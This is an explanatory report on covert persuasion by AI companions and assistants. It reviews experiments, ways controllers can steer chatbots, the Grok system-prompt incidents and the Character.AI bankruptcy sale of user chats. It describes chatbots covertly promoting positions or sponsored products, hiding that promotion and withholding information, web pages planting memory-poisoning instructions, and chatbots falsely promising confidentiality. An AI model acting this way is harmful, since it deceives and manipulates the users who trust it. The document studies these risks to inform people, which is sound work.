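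One reason to expect more from rich data is that demographics are a poor guide to what persuades a person. Yazan and colleagues cite Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz's argument that tailoring a message to a trait can't help if the person doesn't care about that trait. Knowing that Martin, the man whose assistant read his email, is 45 and votes for a particular party hardly narrows down which arguments he will listen to. His emails show that he couldn't pay his winter electricity bill in full, that the next instalment is due on 15 March and that Lena is a friend he makes time for.

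A lender with access to all this could have the assistant mention a loan on 14 March, when Martin is most likely to be worrying about the money. The trials can't measure the value of such timing, because the researchers decided when each conversation took place. The assistant could also link the loan to somebody he cares about by saying that with the bill paid, he could enjoy the weekend with Lena. Tailored phishing emails exploit known relationships in a similar way.

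A controller can also use personal data to choose whom to approach. The trials don't measure this because they assign people at random. In the earlier example, a model flags 135 of 1,000 users as having serious debts, and 40 of them do. If one in ten people with serious debts would accept an expensive loan, and nobody else would, offering it to the flagged users would produce four loans.

But a companion talks to all 1,000 users anyway, and offering the loan to all of them would produce five loans. So the main benefit of the profile for a chatbot is that an irrelevant offer annoys 95 people instead of 950. That matters to a company that wants to keep its users, but the profile doesn't make anyone in debt easier to persuade.

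There are also reasons to think rich data might add little. A model that infers more can get more wrong, and the donation experiments suggest that people respond badly to a message meant for somebody else. If Martin's assistant offered sympathy over a quarrel with his sister, when in fact she had just been working on Sundays, he might wonder what else it had misunderstood. Accurate details can also put people off if the chatbot uses them clumsily. The assistant in the flood-barrier trial announced that it would explain things based on the person's background, which may be partly why tailoring failed there. A controller who wanted to hide the tailoring would leave that announcement out.

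The best evidence against a large effect is that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own explanations of what they believed, and this still added less than one point. Someone's reasons for opposing a policy should be more useful in an argument about it than private data such as their electricity bill. But this evidence is about political opinions, and most private facts have little bearing on those. Whether to take out a loan, change doctors or move closer to a parent depends largely on a person's money, health and family. On those questions, an adviser who has read their emails knows facts that a stranger doesn't, and can choose which to bring up.

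## What happens when a familiar chatbot argues covertly

In almost all the trials described so far, people had one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot that openly argued for a position. The worry about AI companions is that a chatbot somebody already uses and likes could steer them while they talk about other things. Knox and colleagues expect companions to be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because users are attached to them and tell them so much. The closest test of this idea so far, a field experiment from November 2026, found a very small effect.

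### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant that could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, much as ChatGPT does. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by doing paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

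The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant whose system prompt contained a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone). The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. During the final survey, one of those groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

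The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, money or taxes, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. Suppose a woman who opposes basic income asks for help with her budget because her employer has cut her hours. The assistant would help with the budget, then remark that a regular payment to everyone would make months like this easier. This is far subtler than Grok's behavior in 2025, when it brought up claims about South Africa in chats about baseball.

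Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, it has had supporters in both parties, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money.

### One percentage point against twenty-one

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how large or small the true effect could be, given the data.

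| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median number of words about basic income per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group past about 14% of the others, while 0.034 would move them past about 1%. The covert effect is barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction. Surveys during the eight weeks, which included only one of the three questions behind the main result, showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

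The comparison somewhat favours the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it when they found the covert effect was so small. In the large British experiments of 2025, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect.

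### Why the covert effect was so small

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned it in about two of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested conversations about money on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic.

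The figure of 0.034 is the average effect of being in the covert group, including on people who never heard the argument. It is the relevant figure for a controller who wants to shift opinion across a whole user base. The effect on people who did hear the argument must be larger. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed opinions only through those conversations, the effect on the people who heard them is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.067. Velez and colleagues get 0.068 from the unrounded figures, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

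If the covert effect were small only because the argument came up less often, people who heard it should have moved about as far as those in the overt conversation, by 0.36. The covert group as a whole would then have moved by about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), but it moved less than a fifth of that.

Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive either. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on, to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

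The two models were capable of persuading people. When they openly argued about basic income in a separate test, they moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The more likely problem is that a passing remark is a weak argument. People who heard the assistant argue its side heard it in just under three conversations on average, or perhaps 150 words in total over eight weeks. Someone who disagreed could ignore the remark and carry on with their budget, whereas in the overt conversation the chatbot answered their objections.

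The effect may also have faded between mentions. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. For openings in the last seven days, it was 0.087. This is only a hint, because the researchers looked at timing after seeing the main result, and these people may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. But if the effect does fade, a controller would do best to have the chatbot make the argument the day before a vote.

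### Covert persuasion when the user raises the subject

When a user asks about a subject, a chatbot can covertly argue one side without having to bring the subject up itself. Velez and colleagues tested this on the same platform before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health "the way a thoughtful, well-read friend would". The other half got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the covert remarks about basic income. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the original survey, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

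Shopping gives a chatbot an even better opportunity to persuade, because the customer wants a recommendation. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 40.7%. Concealment therefore removed about half of the chatbot's gain over chance, but the share was still nearly double the search page's.

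Choosing a free e-book has low stakes, and most readers would be happy with any of several titles. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that hidden bias also affected political opinions, which should be harder to move. They asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to play a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants submitted a first budget to a chatbot for comment, discussed it, and then revised it. Democrats whose chatbot had a hidden conservative slant cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Nearly half of all participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, which gave it a good opportunity to influence them.

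In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a person had rated very immoral, and the average rating of those acts fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale. It argued for strictness on acts rated only slightly immoral, and their average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The changes were still there two weeks later.

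This result should be confirmed in a larger trial before anyone relies on it much. When people rate something a second time, very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle, which is also the direction the chatbot pushed. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation, but their comparison acts started near the middle, where it would not appear. A stronger design would take acts with equally extreme first ratings and choose at random which ones the chatbot argues about.

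These trials suggest that covert persuasion can work fairly well when the user has already brought up the subject. The basic income experiment tested the harder task of working a subject into conversations about something else.

### What users notice

In the basic income experiment, the covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14). The reaction to the overt chatbot was about ten times as strong. Still, the covert remarks annoyed some users while barely changing anyone's mind, so a company would lose more than it gained by using them.

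Yet the covert group's stated trust in the assistant did not fall, and their use of it did not fall detectably. They sent about four fewer messages each over the eight weeks, with a confidence interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. Payment probably explains part of this. Everybody earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so people who had grown suspicious had a reason to carry on. Users of companion apps, who often pay for them, might leave sooner. On the other hand, participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive content, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

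Few shoppers noticed that the chatbot was steering them. Among those whose chatbot promoted sponsored books, 22.3% reported any bias when it had not been told to hide the promotion, and 14.6% did when it had. People who noticed could usually name the sponsored books. When Salvi and colleagues told everyone which books were sponsored and let them reconsider, the share who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about five percentage points in both groups, but most people who had wanted to keep their book still did.

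Noticing bias may not protect people. In the budget experiment, Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised their chatbot's slant shifted about as much as those who didn't. The researchers didn't assign people to notice the bias, so this is only a correlation. Some participants may have spotted the slant because they paid close attention to the arguments.

### Whether people believe a source they trust

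Since the early 1950s, psychologists studying credibility have generally found that people are more likely to accept a message if they think its source is expert, trustworthy or likeable. In many of these experiments, participants read the same message attributed to different sources, so better arguments can't explain the effect. If the finding carries over to chatbots, a companion that has earned its user's trust should be more persuasive than a stranger.

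The basic income experiment provides only weak support for this. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant before the covert persuasion began, and 0.021 among the rest. This difference was not statistically significant. If trust made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time. The researchers also didn't assign people to trust the assistant, and trusting people may be easier to persuade in general. Even if 0.060 is accurate, it is a sixth of the effect of one overt conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

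Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied one source of trust, the chatbot's record of being right. In four experiments, people answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser before giving a final answer. Some had a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and the researchers concluded that a good record made no difference.

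People in these experiments relied heavily on the reliable chatbot from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the one experiment that compared chatbots with human advisers, people followed the chatbots 83% of the time and the humans 65%. The controller of the assistant Barnes describes, which first earns trust on everyday matters, may therefore not need months of good service to build that trust, though a chatbot caught making mistakes could lose it quickly.

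However, Jones and colleagues chose hard questions. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than chance. It makes sense to take advice when you're guessing, and the answers had no bearing on anyone's values or money. People who already have an opinion on a policy, or on their own marriage, have more reason to resist persuasion.

Trust in a chatbot's competence may also work differently from emotional trust. In the flood-barrier trial, Yazan and colleagues measured both and adjusted for each when analysing the other. People with more trust in the assistant's competence moved further towards its position, while people with more emotional trust moved less. The researchers measured trust after the conversation, so agreeing with the assistant may have made people rate it as more competent. But the result doesn't support the idea that affection alone makes people believe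 a chatbot.

### Trials of closeness and belief

Researchers have only begun to test whether feeling close to a chatbot changes what people believe. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people made small talk with Drew, a friendly chatbot that shared its favourite food and asked about theirs. Drew then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

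All three corrections worked about equally well, so a chatbot that people had come to like was no more persuasive on average than a web page. Belief in the false claim fell by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when Drew made the correction, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry did and 2.6 with the web page. But when Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more. This pattern did not appear with the other two sources.

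That pattern is consistent with closeness making a chatbot more persuasive, but it comes from at most 40 people after a conversation of about 15 minutes. Sen and Lee measured how close people felt instead of assigning them to a friendlier or colder Drew. People who talk openly to a chatbot may simply be more willing to take its word. The corrections were true, so the trial can't show whether closeness would help a chatbot spread a falsehood.

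Participants' comments suggest that a friendly manner can backfire on a controller by making the chatbot seem more dishonest once the user discovers that it has misled them. When another source exposed Drew's mistake, one person concluded that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

A Japanese trial did assign some people to have a friendly chat first, but with a different chatbot from the one that would try to persuade them. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people discussed healthy eating with a persuader chatbot. Three-quarters of them were joined by a second chatbot, Yuu, that seemed to be in the same position as they were. Yuu began by raising doubts, and in two of the groups it then said it was convinced. People's attitudes changed most when Yuu had a friendly chat with them about their habits beforehand and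 later gave in. They changed less when Yuu had the same kind of chat with them but held out.

So rapport didn't automatically make people agree with the persuader. It seems to have mattered mainly when the friendly chatbot set an example. A companion could do this without arguing, for instance by mentioning that it once doubted a supplement but has changed its mind. But most people already accept eating better as a goal, so the trial provides little evidence about views they would defend.

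The trial by Kirk and colleagues varied warmth more rigorously and found that four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot changed people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. But the friendlier versions also claimed to have feelings and experiences, so people may have been responding to those claims rather than to closeness. No published trial appears to have randomly varied how close people feel to a chatbot and then had that chatbot covertly argue for something unrelated.

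### How far the result applies to companions

A companion could well be more persuasive than the assistant in the basic income experiment. People had used the assistant for only four weeks before the covert persuasion began, and they used it more for practical tasks than for company. Its makers also limited it to one brief remark per conversation and used a second model to screen its closing paragraphs, so that the software could delete remarks that seemed forced. A less scrupulous controller could allow longer or more frequent remarks and use post-training to make the model more persuasive, whereas Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt.

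A companion also has more freedom than an assistant to choose the subject. An assistant seems odd if it offers political opinions while helping with a spreadsheet, but friends bring up the news and say what they think of it. A companion with an opinionated character could talk about a policy for ten minutes without seeming out of place. That would be closer to the overt conversation in the experiment, except that the user would think the opinion was part of the character, not something the companion had been instructed to argue.

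But several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be. The researchers picked an issue on which opinions are weak, and tested their instruction beforehand to make sure it produced frequent, natural remarks. They paid people to keep talking, and added features to the platform that steered conversations towards money. Other political subjects offered far fewer openings, with abortion coming up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. Velez and colleagues expect that the effect would be even smaller on a divisive issue or in a high-profile election.

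Having more chances to argue would not, by itself, help a companion much. If it slipped the same short remarks into conversations with every user, and each user was persuaded as much as those who heard them in the experiment, the average effect would rise only from 0.034 to 0.068. To have a much larger effect, the companion would have to argue at greater length, choose its moments better or gain something from the relationship itself. Arguing at greater length makes users more suspicious, and there is little evidence yet on the other two.

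Covert persuasion by a companion is therefore most plausible on subjects that users bring up themselves. They seldom bring up elections, which account for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite. People who confide in a chatbot talk more about their health, money and relationships. A man who asks his companion whether to consolidate his debts has raised the subject himself and expects a recommendation. The e-book experiment is probably a better guide to his case than the one on basic income, although a loan is a much bigger decision than a free book, and he may check the terms before he signs.

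## Who can steer a companion, and what happens when it is sold

Suppose the man who asks his companion about his debts is warmly recommended a particular lender. The lender may have paid the app's owner, an employee may have added its name to the system prompt, or the name may have appeared often in the model's training text. He can't tell from the reply which of these happened. Whether anyone else could find out depends on how the controller steered the companion.

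### Six ways to steer a chatbot

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change. The model processes it before every conversation, so one extra sentence can alter its replies to millions of people within minutes. That sentence doesn't have to explain how to persuade anyone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study in which chatbots with a hidden objective, but no instructions on which tactics to use, steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. Often, someone other than the company that made the model writes the prompt. A bank that rents a model for its app writes its own prompt, and on Character.AI the people who create characters write the guidelines for them. Software can also insert different instructions for different users, so a journalist who tests the app may see nothing unusual.

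A prompt doesn't give complete control, however, because the model's training affects how it responds to an instruction. In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues told the assistant to argue for the policy with some people and against it with others. The first group averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, and the second averaged 1.8. Arguments against the policy were harder to work into conversations naturally, and the assistant often acknowledged its supposed benefits before criticising it.

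Post-training changes the model itself. A developer can reward the model for favouring a product or an opinion until it does so without being instructed to. This takes days or weeks and some expertise, and it leaves no written instruction for a critic to find and quote. Training a model to please an audience can also teach it to mislead people, even if nobody intends it. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would please an audience. A second model played the audience by taking on the personalities of 20 film characters.

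Users notice when retraining changes a chatbot's personality. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people found friendly, with GPT-5. Santa Clara University's *The flip side of interacting for too long with a chatbot* reports that some users grieved for what they called their "only friend". Users complained so loudly that OpenAI brought the old model back for a time. A new owner who retrained a companion heavily could therefore destroy the attachment they had paid for, and would do better to leave its personality alone and change only a few recommendations.

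When a chatbot searches the web, the operator's software decides which pages the model reads. The operator can change the answers by dropping some sites and ranking others higher, even though every link leads to a real article. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. An xAI executive said a new employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

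A controller can also edit a chatbot's memory, which is usually text in a database. Imagine that Martin, whose assistant reads his email, once told it never to suggest loans. If somebody deletes that instruction from its memory, the assistant will treat a loan as an ordinary option the next time he is short of money. Outside businesses have already tried to write to assistants' memories. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had hidden instructions in links and "summarise with AI" buttons on web pages, telling the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted attempts, some of which assistants may have ignored.

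People are easier to influence on subjects they raise themselves, and a controller can encourage them to raise one. Apps do this with suggested questions, notifications and news summaries. Velez and colleagues added an economics story and suggested conversations to their platform, and they estimate that without these the assistant would have needed 11 more weeks to mention basic income to as many people. In 2024, the search company Perplexity began to sell this kind of influence by letting brands sponsor a suggested follow-up question, although it said the brands could not influence the answer.

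Withholding information is the hardest method to notice. A companion could name three lenders to the man in debt and leave out the charity that gives free advice, and everything it told him would be true. Only somebody who already knew about the charity, or who asked several chatbots the same question, would notice the omission.

| Means of control | Who can use it | How fast it works | What trace it leaves |
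|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Owner, business customer, creator of a character, employee with access | Minutes | A written instruction, which users can sometimes extract |
| Post-training | Owner, or a customer who trains its own version | Days or weeks | Training records inside the company, and changes in behaviour that outsiders can measure |
| Choice of sources | Owner, business customer, search provider | Minutes or hours | A pattern in the links across many answers |
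| Edits to memory | Anyone who can add to or change a user's stored notes | By the next conversation | A changed note in one person's account |
| Suggested topics | Owner, or an advertiser who pays the owner | Minutes, but users must take up the suggestion | Text on the user's screen |
| Withheld information | Anyone who controls the prompt, the training, the sources or a filter on replies | Depends on the method | Nothing in a single reply, but gaps compared with other chatbots |

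If a controller steers all users the same way, outsiders can detect it by asking the chatbot the same questions many times. They are unlikely to detect a controller who changes the prompt or the memory only for selected people, unless those people compare their conversations or someone inside the company reveals it.

### Grok's replies about South Africa

The best-known case of a chatbot pushing its controller's subject on users was so clumsy that it came to light within hours. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white people there. Velez and colleagues recount that it did so in replies to posts on the social network X about unrelated matters, including sinus treatments. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted similar claims.

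The next day xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt early the previous morning. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's rules. xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

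If xAI's account is right, one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval, three months after the company had blamed another employee for much the same thing. Outsiders can't tell whether the account is right, because the public would have seen the same replies if someone senior had ordered the change, and the evidence is in xAI's own records.

Publishing the prompts helped only partly, because outsiders need to see everything the model reads. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, and reporters could point to a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the line, but later mainly blamed other instructions that a software update had added separately.

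A companion on a private app would be harder to check than Grok, which answered in public, where thousands of people could compare its replies. If a companion made an odd remark about South Africa to one user, the user might think it was just part of the character's personality.

### Two Chinese chatbots in 2017

Governments can influence chatbots without having access to them. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent offered two chatbots on its messaging service QQ: BabyQ, from the firm Turing Robot, and XiaoBing, a version of Microsoft's Xiaoice. That summer users shared screenshots of the bots' answers to political questions. BabyQ answered "no" when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party. XiaoBing said its "China dream", a phrase echoing one of Xi Jinping's slogans, was to go to America.

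Tencent took both chatbots off QQ and said it was adjusting the service. When Reuters asked BabyQ about the Party on its developer's website in early August, the chatbot suggested changing the subject. The developer may have retrained it or just added a filter for certain words, since either would produce the same evasion.

No government order became public, and there may not have been one. A company that needs the authorities' goodwill to stay in business can work out for itself which answers to remove. China later made the expectation explicit in 2023 rules that require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

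Tencent hadn't built either chatbot, but it could remove both from its service. Companies that carry a companion, such as a messaging service or an app store, can therefore pressure its owner. In this case the result was evasion. Someone who relies on the chatbot for information won't hear criticism of the Party from it, though evasive answers don't convert anyone to the Party's views.

### Commercial motives

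Most owners of companion apps want to earn money from people's wish for company rather than pursue political aims. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that these products turn intimacy into something to sell, and that users can become deeply attached to a companion that can never have a truly mutual relationship with them. Such an owner wants users to keep using the app and paying for it, and may not care what they think about anything else.

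AI companies do have political interests. Velez and colleagues suggest that an AI company is more likely to steer users towards policies that serve it than to take sides on abortion, where it has no obvious stake. They give basic income as one example because people in the industry discuss it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied the effects of basic income. This shows that a motive could exist, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has steered anyone.

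Steering can also happen without anyone deciding to manipulate users. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that advertisers, platform operators, model developers and makers of connected tools can all shape what an AI agent does through contract terms, default settings and commercial incentives. For example, an insurer might give its customers a free wellbeing companion and instruct it, in the system prompt, to suggest the insurer's own helpline before mentioning a therapist. The manager who wrote the instruction may sincerely think the helpline is quicker, but it is also cheaper for the insurer. A customer who hears "why don't you try the helpline first?" from a companion they like has no reason to think about the insurer's costs.

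These incentives are changing fastest in advertising. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The ads are labeled and appear below the reply. OpenAI says the ads don't affect replies, advertisers can't see conversations, and ads are kept away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. But it chooses ads based on the subject of the conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats.

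In December 2025 Meta began using what people tell its Meta AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram, except in a few places, including the European Union and Britain. Someone who chats about hiking might then see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would exclude conversations about subjects including religion, health, politics and sexual orientation, but its list did not include debt, loneliness or divorce.

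In both arrangements the user can still tell which content is advertising. The man with debts might find it unsettling to see a lender's name under his companion's reply, but he would know that the lender had paid to be there. The worry about companions is mostly that advertisers could pay for what the chatbot itself says. Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which comes closer to this, though much depends on how clearly xAI labels the paid suggestions. The e-book trial by Salvi and colleagues shows why advertisers would want this.

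### The "Fake Friend Dilemma"

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) names this conflict of interest, which arises when users trust an AI agent that appears supportive but pursues goals at odds with their own. Erickson divides the resulting harms into covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

All four could happen to the man who is worried about his debts. His companion could recommend a lender because the lender paid it to, which is covert advertising. It could keep blaming his situation on one political party because the companion's owner supports the other, which is propaganda. It could nudge him by suggesting every Friday that he deserves a treat, because a delivery company pays for each order. And it could record how worried he is, so that its owner can sell the information or use it to set the price of a subscription. This last harm doesn't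 require the companion to influence him, so it can occur even if companions turn out to be poor persuaders.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. The e-book trial supports the concern about covert advertising, at least for cheap products that people are already shopping for. The basic income experiment found only a tiny effect, which suggests that propaganda is much less effective when a chatbot has to slip it into conversations about other things. Surveillance is the best-documented harm, since developers of small companion apps have admitted to reading users' chats.

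Erickson's definition also covers many human relationships. A bank adviser who earns commission seems supportive but has their own goals, and most customers know this and allow for it. People who treat a companion as a friend are less likely to know or allow for this. They may not know who owns the app, and the owner can change.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, is in bankruptcy and about to change owners. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. By the autumn of 2026 it had about 12 million monthly active users, although other accounts put the figure at 20 million, and users typically spent two hours a day on the app. Families had sued the company over children's suicides and self-harm, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating it. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just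 Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), Adams blamed the bankruptcy on legal costs, difficulty making a profit, and investors' worries about the lawsuits.

The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts and sells assets under court supervision. Disney had already offered $20 million to license some of the technology, but the offer excluded the app and the chats, so the company needed another buyer for those.

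On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users in any sale. One of their worries was that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's limits on what minors could do on the platform, because the company had adopted them voluntarily, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The most important of these limits dates from 2025, when the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

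Their filing also described a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised confidentiality. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the chatbot as saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A chatbot cannot make that promise for the company, which stores the conversation.

The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, objected on 27 October and quoted a similar promise. When someone asked a chatbot whether their conversations would be shared, it replied, "Not without your explicit permission", and called itself "a safe, confidential space". But the company's privacy policy seemed to allow it to sell at least some users' chats. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee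 called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy.

The company replied that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered a review, and on 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to conduct it. It covers any sale that involves accounts, chats, sensitive personal information or the AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

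### A buyer one day old

On 5 November Character.AI published a standard contract for anyone who wanted the assets that Disney had not bid for. It contained none of the nine conditions on users' data that the states had asked for (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 13 November someone registered a Delaware company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The next day Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, whose offer sets the auction's minimum price. The new company offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities.

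*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two sides signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order that would transfer chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale, and the court order was not to impose any that the buyer hadn't agreed to. Any lasting protection would therefore have to come from the judge or existing law.

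Users also couldn't find out at first who was behind the new company. On 19 November Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a venture fund managed by Octave wholly owns the buyer.

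By then the states had filed a further objection, dated 20 November, and their coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the data included internet addresses, location information, and internal risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the company from selling sensitive chats or chats that users had written as minors. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude such data.

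The app has many more accounts than active users. If there are 21 million accounts in the United States and 12 million active users worldwide, at least 9 million of the American accounts are inactive in a typical month, assuming one account per user. The records for sale may include those of someone who confided in a character for a few weeks in 2024 and then forgot about it.

### What the auction decided

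The auction took place on 1 December. Character.AI announced the next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won. If that purchase falls through, Immersive Holdings is next in line to buy.

Reports of the price differ because they describe different things. The $10 million was the opening bid in November. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid included $24.7 million in cash. Other forms of payment brought the total to more than $32 million, the figure in the company's announcement. Disney's $20 million is for a separate licence that doesn't include users' chats.

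Neither deal was final in early December, so headlines that call the app "sold" are premature. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve the deals, and the company expected to complete both around the end of the month.

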